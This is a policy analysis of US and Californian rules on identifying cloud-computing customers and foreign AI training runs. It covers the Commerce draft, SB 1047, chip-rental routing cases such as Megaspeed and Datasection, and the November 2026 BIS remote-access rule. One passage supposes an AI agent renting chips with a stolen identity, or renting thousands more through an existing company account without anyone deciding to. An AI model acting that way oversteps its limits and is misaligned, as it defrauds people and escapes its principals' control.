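The draft dealt directly with AI in Section 7.308. A provider would have to tell the department about any transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks.

The report would identify the customer and its ultimate beneficial owner. It would also give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, the type of chip, the customer's methods of protecting the model's weights, and any serious security breaches in the past four years. The department did not explain how to estimate the number of operations. A provider that assumed 40% utilisation and one that assumed peak speed would report very different figures for the same rental.

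The provider would have 15 days to report a transaction after it occurred or after learning of it. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to report to the provider, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. Because "transaction" included proposed deals, these periods could begin when a contract was signed, before any computing took place.

The department gave four examples of who would have to report:

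- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines.
- An American company invests in a foreign developer, partly in computing credits, and has reason to believe that the developer will use them for such a model.
- An American company agrees to train a smaller model for a foreign client, then finds during training that the model will qualify after all.
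- An American company trains a qualifying model for a foreign client on machines in somebody else's building. The company reports, and the landlord does not.

### What a provider "knows"

The duty depended on the provider's "knowledge", a term the department borrowed from export controls. It covers both certainty about a fact and awareness that the fact is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or deliberate avoidance of facts. *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, says this includes wilful blindness. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips uses the same definition.

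Suppose a foreign start-up announces that it will build a rival to the leading models, then rents 48,000 H100s for 60 days. The provider would probably have "knowledge" even if it avoided asking what the chips were for. If the start-up had instead said it needed the chips to run a chatbot, and nothing contradicted this, the provider might not have "knowledge", even if the start-up was training a model.

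This standard protects honest providers from liability for what they cannot see. It also discourages them from monitoring closely, because a provider that collects detailed telemetry will find more facts it has to report. The ban on deliberate avoidance helps only where an official can show that the provider suspected something, which would be hard if the provider had, for ordinary commercial reasons, never installed the monitoring tools.

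### Which models?

The department never settled which models section 7.308 covered. A model would qualify if it could help with cyberattacks and either met the conditions for a "dual-use foundation model" or had other "technical parameters of concern". A dual-use foundation model meant a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters and a serious potential for harm, but the department did not define "technical parameters of concern". It planned to set the exact conditions in later notices, and mentioned the computing used in pretraining as one possible condition. Biden's order had set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations, but the draft rule did not include it.

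BSA pointed out that a provider can't tell whether a customer's model will be good at writing malicious messages. It asked for a fixed threshold, such as the order's 10^26 operations, on the computing that a foreign customer accesses. It conceded that this would catch some customers who weren't training models and miss some powerful smaller models. But a provider could apply such a threshold, at least roughly, using its billing records, which don't show a model's parameters or dangerous capabilities.

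BSA also objected that providers don't have much of the information required for the report, such as a customer's past security breaches, and that their contracts often forbid them to look for it. It further argued that making providers report this information unprompted would skip the legal steps required by the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what a provider may tell the government about its subscribers. As BSA reads the law, officials need a subpoena for names and payment details, a court order for other records, and a warrant for the content of communications.

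The legal objection does not affect most of the identity programme, since providers would keep those records until an investigator presented a valid legal demand. It is much more serious for section 7.308, which relied on providers reporting without being asked. The department never had to answer the objection because it did not issue a final rule. BSA suggested that foreign customers report their own computing to the US government and that providers only check that they had done so. This would avoid much of the conflict, but officials would get their figures on computing from the customers, who have the most reason to conceal it. The reports would be more useful to officials if providers also had to confirm that the figures were plausible.

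### The cost estimate

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that compliance would cost US companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mostly because the bureau did not know how many firms it would regulate. The low estimate starts from about 25 core providers and assumes that 20 of them would need a new programme. The high estimate adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers in a 2020 census count, although the bureau thought most of them did not resell cloud services.

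The estimates per firm are closer together, at about $13,500 and $93,500. They assume that each firm opens 100 to 1,000 new foreign accounts a year and that each account takes 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39. Those numbers may suit a small reseller, but they seem far too low for a global cloud company whose customers sign up online. A million new accounts a year would cost $39 million at the same rate, excluding the cost of sorting American customers from foreign ones.

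The department also estimated that reporting a large training run would take an average of 20 minutes. The report would include the customer's security policies and a four-year history of breaches. The department did not put a monetary value on the benefits because it lacked data.

### What became of the draft

No final rule has been found as of December 2026. AGORA, which collected its copy of the text in March 2025, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. American providers therefore have no duty under the proposal to verify foreign customers, certify a programme or report foreign training runs.

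The November 2026 rule on remote access is separate from this draft and falls under the export-control regulations. The department could still finish the identity programme under the 2021 order. It would need a new basis to revive the reports on AI training, because the instruction to write them ended with the 2023 order.

### California's SB 1047

California's bill mainly covered the safety duties of AI developers, but it also placed duties on anyone operating a "computing cluster". It defined this as machines joined by a very fast network with a combined peak of at least 10^20 operations per second (about 101,000 H100s), the same capacity as in Biden's order. The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model", initially one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

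| | Commerce draft | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Foreign customers, and US customers with a foreign beneficial owner | All, including American ones |
| Threshold for identity checks | None | Enough computing to train a covered model |
| Beneficial owner | Required | Not mentioned |
| Purpose of use | Only for reports on AI training | Required |
| Records | Two years after closure or last use | Seven years |
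| What the government receives | Yearly certificates, reports on training runs | Records on request |
| Power to stop the work | Through special measures or account closure | Operator must be able to shut down the customer's resources |

SB 1047 was better suited to monitoring AI development. It applied regardless of a customer's nationality and did not cover small customers. Its weak point was the phrase "sufficient to train", because the bill did not specify a period. Heim and Egan's 48,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in 60 days, but 4,096 would need nearly two years at the same utilisation. An operator would have had to decide whether the smaller rental counted.

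Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He did not single out the duties on cluster operators.

### A US subsidiary of a foreign group

Suppose a listed company in Shanghai owns all of a Delaware company, which rents 4,096 chips from an American provider. The Delaware company is a US person because it was formed under US law. Whether the Commerce draft covers its account depends on its beneficial owners, who must be individuals, so the Shanghai company doesn't count as one. If no shareholder of the Shanghai company has a 25% stake, the provider must look for whoever has substantial control.

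Two providers could reach opposite results for the same ownership, depending on whom each identifies as the beneficial owner. If a provider identifies the group's chairman in Shanghai, the account has a foreign beneficial owner and the rules apply. If it identifies the subsidiary's manager in California, the rules do not apply, even if the manager is a Chinese citizen, because anyone located in the United States is a US person.

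The training report would not clearly solve the problem. It covered transactions "for, or on behalf of" a foreign person, which includes the parent in Shanghai. But the draft also exempted accounts opened for the use of a US person with only American beneficial owners, so the provider would have to know whether the subsidiary was working for itself or for its parent. This question would not have arisen under SB 1047. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule avoids the search for an individual by using the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters.

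### A reseller that hides its clients

Under the draft, the customer is whoever contracts with the provider. In the example of the 4,000 resold chips, that is the reseller, not the four firms that use the chips. An honest reseller would identify all four firms under its own programme. The provider would tell the department about the reseller and its procedures, but would not routinely pass on the firms' names.

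A dishonest reseller could conceal its business by opening an ordinary account as, for example, an engineering company. Its documents and owner would be genuine, and the provider could complete the first three tasks without a mistake. The provider might discover the reseller's clients only by monitoring the account, for example if it saw logins from four unrelated companies, and the draft contained little about such monitoring. The provider would also have no reason to carry out its duties towards foreign resellers.

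A reseller could also stop renting out servers and instead offer a finished training service, in which clients upload data and the reseller runs its own software. BSA wanted the final rule to exclude such services explicitly from the identity programme. The clients' names might then not be recorded in any company's programme, although an American company that trained a qualifying model for a foreign client would still have to report it. Law firms expect the newer export rule to lead suppliers to look beyond their direct customers. For example, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises that suppliers may need to learn about their customers' customers.

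### An account opened by an AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, such as signing up for a service, with little supervision. Under the draft, an agent could not be a customer, because a customer must be an individual (a natural person) or an entity (a company or other organisation). The provider would have to identify the person or organisation for whom the agent acted.

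If a company tells its agent to rent 64 chips, the company is the customer and the provider can check its identity as usual. If the agent uses somebody else's identity, this is fraud, which the provider may or may not detect. An agent acting on nobody's instructions would have no customer behind it. In principle, the provider could not form a reasonable belief about the customer's identity and could refuse the account. But the agent might supply a stolen name and a working payment card, and the provider would then record as its customer a person who knew nothing about the rental.

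An agent with access to an account that its company opened years ago could rent thousands more chips without a new identity check, because the draft required those checks mainly when an account was opened or ownership changed. The provider would know which company to bill, but could not tell from its identity records whether anyone there had decided to rent the chips.

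## Renting through affiliates, resellers and third countries

Routing means arranging a rental so that the quantity of computing stays the same but the name, the company or the place on the record changes. Suppose a developer in Shanghai needs 4,096 chips for 60 days. It can rent them in Malaysia under its own name, have a subsidiary in Singapore sign the contract, or go through a reseller. The provider would record 5,898,240 chip-hours each time, but the account would belong to the developer, the subsidiary or the reseller. (Splitting a workload is a different technique, because it makes the quantity on each record smaller.)

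Routing isn't necessarily secret or illegal. The public cases involve three kinds of arrangement:

- **Lawful rental abroad:** A company rents chips in its own name in a country where the provider may lawfully have them.
- **Rental through an affiliate or reseller:** Another company signs the contract. The provider may know perfectly well whose work the chips will do.
- **Concealment:** Somebody gives the provider or an official a false or incomplete account of who will use the chips, or where the chips are.

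The number of companies involved doesn't reliably show whether anyone is hiding something, because a customer can fully disclose a long chain of companies or hide something with a single false declaration.

Usage records rarely show who is using the chips, but four checks can help. An ownership check traces the customer to its ultimate parent. A payment check examines the source of the money. An end-user statement is a signed declaration of who will use the chips, where and for what. A site visit establishes whether the machines are where their owner claims.

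Journalists uncovered most of the public cases through leaked contracts, company filings and people with inside knowledge. Ordinary rentals seldom make the news, so these cases don't show how common each arrangement is.

### Rentals in Indonesia, Japan and Australia

In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai, was the customer for about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. According to PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up*, Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, sold 32 racks of the chips to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million. Aivres had already helped Indosat sign up INF Tech as a customer. Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government blacklisted in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company.

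INF Tech told the newspaper that it did no military research and complied with US export controls. Lawyers the newspaper consulted thought the arrangement was lawful.

INF Tech reportedly signed the contract itself, so Indosat's usage records would have shown a Chinese customer with 32 racks of 72 chips each, or 2,304 chips in total. They would not have shown whether INF Tech let anyone else use the chips, or whether it trained the financial and scientific models it planned. An end-user statement could have covered both points, but it would have depended on INF Tech's honesty. An ownership check would have revealed more about the seller than the customer.

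The chain was longer in Japan. Datasection, a former marketing services company, signed a $406 million contract in July 2025 with what it called one of the world's largest cloud providers. It agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 B200 chips near Osaka. The *Financial Times* identified the user as Tencent, a Chinese internet company, and the intermediary as NowNaw, a Tokyo firm. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, a Russian summary of that reporting, adds that Datasection made a second deal, worth $800 million, for a site in Sydney with tens of thousands of B300s. Datasection would not name its customer but said that Nvidia and the US Commerce Department had approved its use of the chips. Everyone involved claimed to be complying with the law.

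If NowNaw held the account, Datasection's usage records would have shown the full amount of computing, but under NowNaw's name instead of Tencent's. If the first contract covered 5,000 chips for three years, the price was about $3.09 per chip-hour, an ordinary rate that would not have aroused suspicion. Checking who owned NowNaw might not have led to Tencent, since an intermediary can be independent of its client. Requiring NowNaw to name its customers in an end-user statement would have been more useful.

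Other deals were still plans when journalists described them. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, intended to lease computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a *Financial Times* story reprinted by CNA. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* recounts a *New York Times* report on A201, a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027 and expected to serve a large Chinese technology company. A planned data centre has no usage records, so an official could learn about such deals only from contracts, loans and equipment orders. Loan documents may be the most informative, because banks want to know who will pay the rent.

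### The commercial case for renting abroad

Chinese developers had reason to rent chips abroad because they could not lawfully buy the most advanced ones, and smuggled chips were expensive. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* reports that a rack of B300s sold for about $600,000 internationally and about $2.8 million in China in October 2026. Under BIS's earlier advice, renting was not an export. Some lawyers and officials dispute how far that advice went, which is better discussed alongside the November 2026 rule.

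Some of the demand may also have been local. Alibaba, for example, owns Lazada, a South-East Asian shopping site, and might want computing power near Lazada's users even if it could buy any chip it wanted in China.

Providers needed large customers to finance their purchases. Datasection could hardly have bought $272 million worth of chips without a customer to pay for them. Host countries gained construction, rent and electricity sales, and CNA reports that billions of dollars went into data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Indosat's chief executive said that American and Chinese customers were subject to the same Indonesian regulation. Singapore's home ministry does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but does prosecute companies that use fraud to get around them, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*.

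For these reasons, it is risky to treat a foreign address or a Singapore subsidiary as a sign of guilt. A provider that had no duty to ask about a customer's parent company may not have asked because the answer would not have affected the sale.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the largest and most disputed case. *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Shilov's summary of an October 2025 *New York Times* investigation, says Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. The newspaper alleged that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips and either made them available to Chinese companies or sent them to China. Renting out chips in Malaysia to Chinese companies could be lawful, but sending the same chips to Shanghai without a US licence would not be.

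In December 2026 Reuters described 110 internal contract approvals from Megaspeed's records, dated 2024 and 2025 and worth about US$13.3 billion. AsiaOne carried the story as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), with the total in Singapore dollars. The total is a poor measure of Megaspeed's business because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. Reuters could not establish which deals the parties completed or who used the computing power.

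One customer appears repeatedly: Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists several of its agreements, along with orders that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, placed with Aivres. Some of the quantities match:

| Apex's agreement with Megaspeed | Speedmatrix's order from Aivres |
|---|---|
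| 2,248 "computing modules", $445 million | 2,248 servers with H200 chips, $547 million |
| 44,820 petaflops of extra capacity, $1.1 billion | 249 GB300 "computing modules", $804 million |

A petaflop here is 10^15 operations per second. Divided among 249 modules, 44,820 petaflops is exactly 180 per module, which is about right for a rack of 72 GB300 chips doing 16-bit arithmetic. The matches suggest that Speedmatrix ordered these machines to serve Apex, but they do not prove that Aivres delivered them or that Apex used them. If Speedmatrix did order them for Apex, the second agreement alone would have covered almost 18,000 chips, with an aggregate TPP of at least 717 million, about 60 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

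Apex was to pay refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440, or about $3.45 million per system. The 249 GB300 modules cost Speedmatrix about $3.8 million each, including a share of the $136 million total for extra components. If the systems were similar, Apex was advancing most of the price of the hardware and so partly financing its purchase. The US rules of 2023 were meant to curb shipments of restricted chips that somebody else acquires for a Chinese company. A monthly usage record would not show the deposits, so only a payment check would find them.

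Company registers contain more evidence of the financial connection. They show that Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex in June 2024 and that the pledge was still active in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. The pledge was security for a loan, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

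Tracing Apex's ownership was fairly easy, because Singapore's register lists Alibaba Group Holding as its ultimate holding company. But Alibaba Group Holding is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so someone who recorded only the place of incorporation would miss the connection with China. Megaspeed's ownership is harder to trace, because its owner is a little-known Singapore company called Swiftdata. When The Straits Times visited Swiftdata's registered address, it found what appeared to be an interior design firm, whose co-founder denied knowing either company.

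Megaspeed's usage records, if it kept the usual ones, would show how much of this capacity each account received. They could also reveal double counting. Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian companies signed about $300 million in cloud-service agreements with each other. If the Malaysian company rented 1,000 chips to the Singapore company, which rented them to Apex, both could record the same chip-hours. An official who added the two sets of records would count those chip-hours twice.

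Connection addresses might show where users logged in from, but not reliably whether Alibaba was using the chips itself or renting them to its own cloud customers. An official would need Apex's records or an end-user statement from Apex to determine which.

### Investigations of Megaspeed

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Singapore opened an inquiry in February 2025. According to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*, US investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. Speedmatrix's order with Aivres for the 249 GB300 modules is dated July. Because the order was not placed with Nvidia, a ban on sales to Megaspeed would work only if Nvidia's other customers followed it and recognised Megaspeed's subsidiaries. Aivres may never have filled the order.

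BIS officers visited Megaspeed on 24 June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. A visit can show that servers are in a building on a given day, but not who is using them remotely. Singapore's police wanted to know whether servers declared for Malaysia had gone somewhere else. They could not rely on the companies' declarations, so they asked for records from the United States and the destination countries. The home ministry complained that Supermicro, an American server maker, had given only "limited cooperation".

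By early December 2026 the evidence on the main claims was as follows:

| Claim | Evidence and response |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's subsidiary contracted for computing power from Megaspeed | Documented in the internal approvals, but not how much it received |
| Chinese companies used the chips remotely | Alleged; the approvals do not show it |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Suspected; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and US authorities have disclosed no charges |
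| Apex diverted chips | The US government cited a risk of diversion; Alibaba denies that it happened |
| Alice Huang committed offences over declarations about servers | Singapore police found insufficient evidence, but warned her for playing down her role in the company |

On 23 November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed and Apex on its Entity List. A listing is a judgement about risk, not a conviction. Malaysia's trade ministry is investigating whether Speedmatrix re-exported any chips, but Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

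Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to count its chips and review its compliance. A reliable count, matched to serial numbers, could largely answer the accusation of smuggling, but it would do little to identify who rented the chips.

### When the machines leave the data centre

Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware at a data centre in Shanghai by reading loan documents. A Chinese company had offered a GB300 rack as collateral and given its serial number. Bloomberg entered the number into a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had made the rack. Gigabyte refused to say who had bought it. The site has links to Alice Huang, and the borrower describes itself as a service provider to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware there, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

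Customs declarations can be unreliable. A record from May 2025 shows that another company at the site received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia, described as "storage chassis" at $264,108 each. That is far too much for a storage chassis but close to the price of about $244,000 that Speedmatrix agreed to pay for each H100 server. The form also used the product code for computing servers. The discrepancy is a strong reason for an inspection, although it does not identify the chips.

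Usage records are of little help once hardware has moved. An honest provider's records would stop for the missing machines, but a dishonest provider could keep billing an affiliate for them, and the false entries would look like any other rental. Inspectors would have to visit the data centre and compare serial numbers with the purchase records. Power readings could show them where to look first, since a hall that has lost its servers draws much less electricity.

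Singapore is prosecuting a separate case about purchases rather than rentals. Prosecutors say two companies bought 917 servers with restricted Nvidia hardware from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, and that the companies had reason to believe the servers were linked to crime. They have charged five people and six companies in the wider case, and these charges remain allegations.

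### Nvidia's limit on Chinese business

In early November 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had begun to restrict how much business its data-centre customers could do with Chinese companies, requiring at least 51% to come from elsewhere. According to the newspaper's sources, Nvidia introduced the condition that summer for future contracts worldwide, and its sales staff told customers about it verbally. The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the story. Yeni Safak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* reports that Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it to AFP, but said that American chips should win business around the world.

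Reports differ on whether the 51% is a share of revenue (TechRadar) or of services sold (Yeni Safak and The Standard). Suppose a provider rents 5,500 chips to Chinese companies at a discounted $2 an hour and 4,500 to other customers at $3. Chinese customers would account for 55% of the chip-hours but only 45% of the revenue, so the provider would pass a test based on revenue and fail one based on chip-hours.

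Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* points out that operators would now have to track the Chinese share of their business. Their billing systems can supply the quantities, but the operators have to decide which customers are Chinese. Apex is a Singapore company with a Chinese parent, and NowNaw is a Tokyo company that reportedly acted for a Chinese client. An operator that classified both by billing address could report no Chinese business from either. An ownership check would reveal Apex's Chinese parent, but for NowNaw the operator would need an end-user statement.

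A percentage limit also doesn't cap the amount of computing that Chinese companies can rent. A provider with 10,000 chips could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies, while one with 100,000 could rent 49,000 to them. A small provider with one large Chinese customer would be affected most, even if that customer used far fewer chips. A Singapore provider complained that it was difficult to find enough international customers outside the United States and that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business".

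The condition soon mattered less in South-East Asia. The US government announced its own rule on remote access, which Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* describes as an attempt to stop cloud rentals from defeating chip controls. Nvidia then told server makers to halt shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to CNA. Some of the bankers behind Aolani's project stopped issuing about $500 million in credit, and ByteDance was considering dropping the deal. Nvidia can halt shipments without knowing who a provider's customers are, but the halt also affects providers that have no Chinese customers.

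## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips

A US rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that companies from China or certain other countries will have remote access to more than a set amount of computing power there. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. It is an "interim final rule", so companies must already obey it, but BIS is taking comments until mid-January 2027 and may revise it.

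BIS's older controls applied to shipping chips, but it was unclear whether they also applied to renting them out. The answer affects how likely the new rule is to survive a court challenge.

### Is renting out a chip an export?

When a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays in Malaysia and the company receives the results of its calculations. In January 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US rules on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses. It repeated the advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley.

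In its opinion on grid and cloud computing, BIS also considered whether a provider exports the data that its customers' calculations produce. It started from the definition of an exporter, which is roughly the person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control sending items out of the country. If a customer chooses the calculation and downloads the result, the provider does not obviously have that authority. According to the Japanese company Timewell, the advice meant that a provider did not have to ask for a customer's nationality.

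The advice concerned computing as a service. A company that shipped a restricted chip to a foreign data centre still needed any licence the chip required. Much of the later dispute is about this difference between providing computing and exporting chips.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, required a licence to supply advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. National Law Review points out that the rule did not expressly mention rental. In the same proceeding, BIS asked the public about infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and Heim and Egan replied with a comment in December 2023.

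The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS (2025) issued in January 2025, dealt with remote users directly. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with an exemption for orders of up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per customer per year. Data-centre operators could get advance approval if they accepted certain conditions. Under these, an operator needed further permission to train the most advanced models as a service for a company headquartered outside a list of favoured countries. It could fine-tune such a model without permission if this took no more than 25% of the operations used in the original training. A provider could hardly have applied that limit from its billing records, because they don't show the number of operations used for either the fine-tuning or the original training.

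Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025, but BIS told its officials that month not to enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises the guidance BIS issued instead. If an IaaS provider trained models for companies headquartered in China, anyone supplying it with chips was to treat the training as a warning sign of use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained a model capable of supporting such uses could be added to the Entity List. The guidance depended on what a model might be used for and set no limit on how much computing a Chinese company could rent.

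In January 2026 BIS also began to consider, case by case, licences to sell H200s and similar chips to buyers in China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required the buyer to check its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. This requirement covered only chips that went to China under licence.

### Which chips and which data centres

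The central provision of the November rule is section 744.24 of the EAR, which applies to exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

The rule covers advanced AI chips, the computers and servers that contain them, and related software and technology. On the US control list, the chips come under 3A090 (except paragraph c) and the computers under 4A090. Entries ending in ".z" cover the same kind of hardware when the list classifies it elsewhere, for example as encryption equipment. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule does not change the technical definition of a controlled chip.

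US law already covers many chips made abroad, and another National Law Review (2026) article explains that such a chip remains controlled under the rule after somebody builds it into a foreign server. Foreign products with only a small share of American content are usually exempt from the EAR, but under the rule a supplier that knows about a restricted use cannot rely on that exemption.

The data centre can be in any foreign country, including an American ally. WilmerHale notes that American companies' foreign data centres are not exempt.

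### The threshold and linked data centres

A licence is required when a data centre provides, or will provide, restricted companies with access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The data centre's size doesn't matter, so a site with 800 H100s exceeds the threshold if a Chinese company rents them all, while a site with 100,000 chips and no restricted customers stays below it. None of the law firms lists a minimum duration as a condition, so even a one-day rental seems to count.

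WilmerHale considers the threshold low because the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders was more than twice as high. The comparison is only approximate, since the older figure limited a customer's purchases over a year, whereas the new one limits access across data centres.

It is less clear whose access an operator should add together, because the law firms' summaries refer sometimes to access for "a company" and sometimes to access for "companies". If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at one site, each has access to about 6.3 million TPP and together they have 12.7 million. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the computing they allocate to each customer group, which fits the narrower reading, under which unrelated companies are counted separately. An operator would be safer adding up the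 access of all restricted customers.

The operator must also add up access across "linked data centers", whose networks allow them to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". A digital link is enough. This stops an operator from dividing one large rental between two buildings. But large cloud companies routinely move work and copies of data between sites, so a literal reading might make a provider's whole foreign network one linked data centre. Its sales staff in Oslo would then need to know what their colleagues in Tokyo had rented to the same customer.

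### Who counts as a restricted company

A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Katten names 24 countries in the group, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela, while National Law Review counts 22. The rule refers to the group by name, so the current list in the regulations determines which countries are covered. China includes Hong Kong for this purpose, according to Morrison Foerster.

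This ultimate-parent test does not depend on the billing address or place of incorporation. A Singapore company is restricted if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Beijing, even if the parent is incorporated elsewhere. A Shanghai subsidiary of a French group would probably also be restricted, since its own headquarters are in China.

BIS expects data centres to check more than where a customer is headquartered. They should also find out whether anyone located in a restricted country owns or controls the customer, directly or indirectly. BIS wants to prevent companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. For example, a founder who lives in Shenzhen might personally own a company run from Singapore. Because it has no parent company in China, the company seems to pass the headquarters test, but the data centre would still have to look into its ownership. Jones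 Day describes the licence requirement itself as covering companies that individuals in China own or control. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also interprets BIS's concept of a parent as including control. A supplier in this position would be wise to ask BIS before shipping.

### Knowledge and customer checks

A supplier, such as a server maker, needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which again includes awareness that the use is highly probable. To show that it lacks knowledge, the supplier must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers and be able to give that information to BIS.

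If the data centre refuses, or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use. The supplier must resolve the doubt before it ships the chips. This removes much of the advantage a company could have gained from ignorance under the 2024 draft. A data centre that wants chips now has a reason to collect ownership documents, because its supplier may otherwise refuse to sell.

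The presumption is less useful against a data centre that supplies plausible but false information. According to Legal 500, the supplier should confirm that the data centre checks its customers' ownership. The supplier apparently does not have to repeat each check. BIS can also notify a supplier in writing that certain shipments need a licence, which would make it hard for the supplier to claim ignorance later.

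Besides checks on ownership, Katten recommends that data centre operators ask customers what they will use the chips for, including whether they will train models. Operators should also prohibit resale to restricted companies by contract, and have the right to audit customers and suspend their access. Katten advises lenders to make similar checks, since an operator that loses a large customer may be unable to repay its loans.

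### Changes after delivery

Suppose a Norwegian data centre buys 2,000 H100s for European customers, and a year later wants to rent 800 of them to a Beijing company. The chips would stay in Norway, but the Beijing company would have access to about 12.7 million TPP. BIS treats such a change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", so the operator must get a licence first. The licence requirement applies even to an operator that had no part in the original shipment.

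Suppliers that ship without a licence must now warn recipients in writing that switching to a restricted use later requires BIS's authorisation. The operator then needs a running total of the capacity it has allocated to each restricted customer. Its reservation records list the chips but not the customer's ultimate parent.

A data centre that already provided this much access before the rule was published had 90 days from the effective date (until 17 February 2027) to obtain a licence to continue. Applying by then was apparently not enough. BIS calls this level of access "significant" without defining the word, though WilmerHale thinks it probably means more than 12,000,000 TPP. No licence exceptions are available. BIS reviews these applications case by case, whereas it normally refuses licences for direct sales to restricted companies.

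### The exclusion for recommender systems

An operator does not need a licence under section 744.24 if it provides the computing exclusively for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop or ranks posts on a social network. The system must do nothing else, so one that also generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify.

If a Chinese company used 900 H100s to rank videos during the day and to train a chatbot at night, the exclusion would not apply. To use the exclusion, a supplier must file a report with BIS online. According to Katten, the report includes the customer's identity, the aggregate TPP and the checks the supplier carried out. BIS can learn from the filing who claims the exclusion and for how much capacity, but it cannot confirm from the operator's bills what the customer ran.

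Katten also found that the rule's introduction contradicts the regulation itself. In the introduction, BIS says that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, which would make the exclusion almost useless to them. The regulation would normally prevail, but Katten advises companies to confirm that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

### The older control and the 50% test

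In the introduction, BIS also interprets the 2023 control, section 744.23. It considers chips to be "for" a restricted company if the company buys them, directly or indirectly, or if it is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre's computing capacity. "Primary" means more than 50% of the total.

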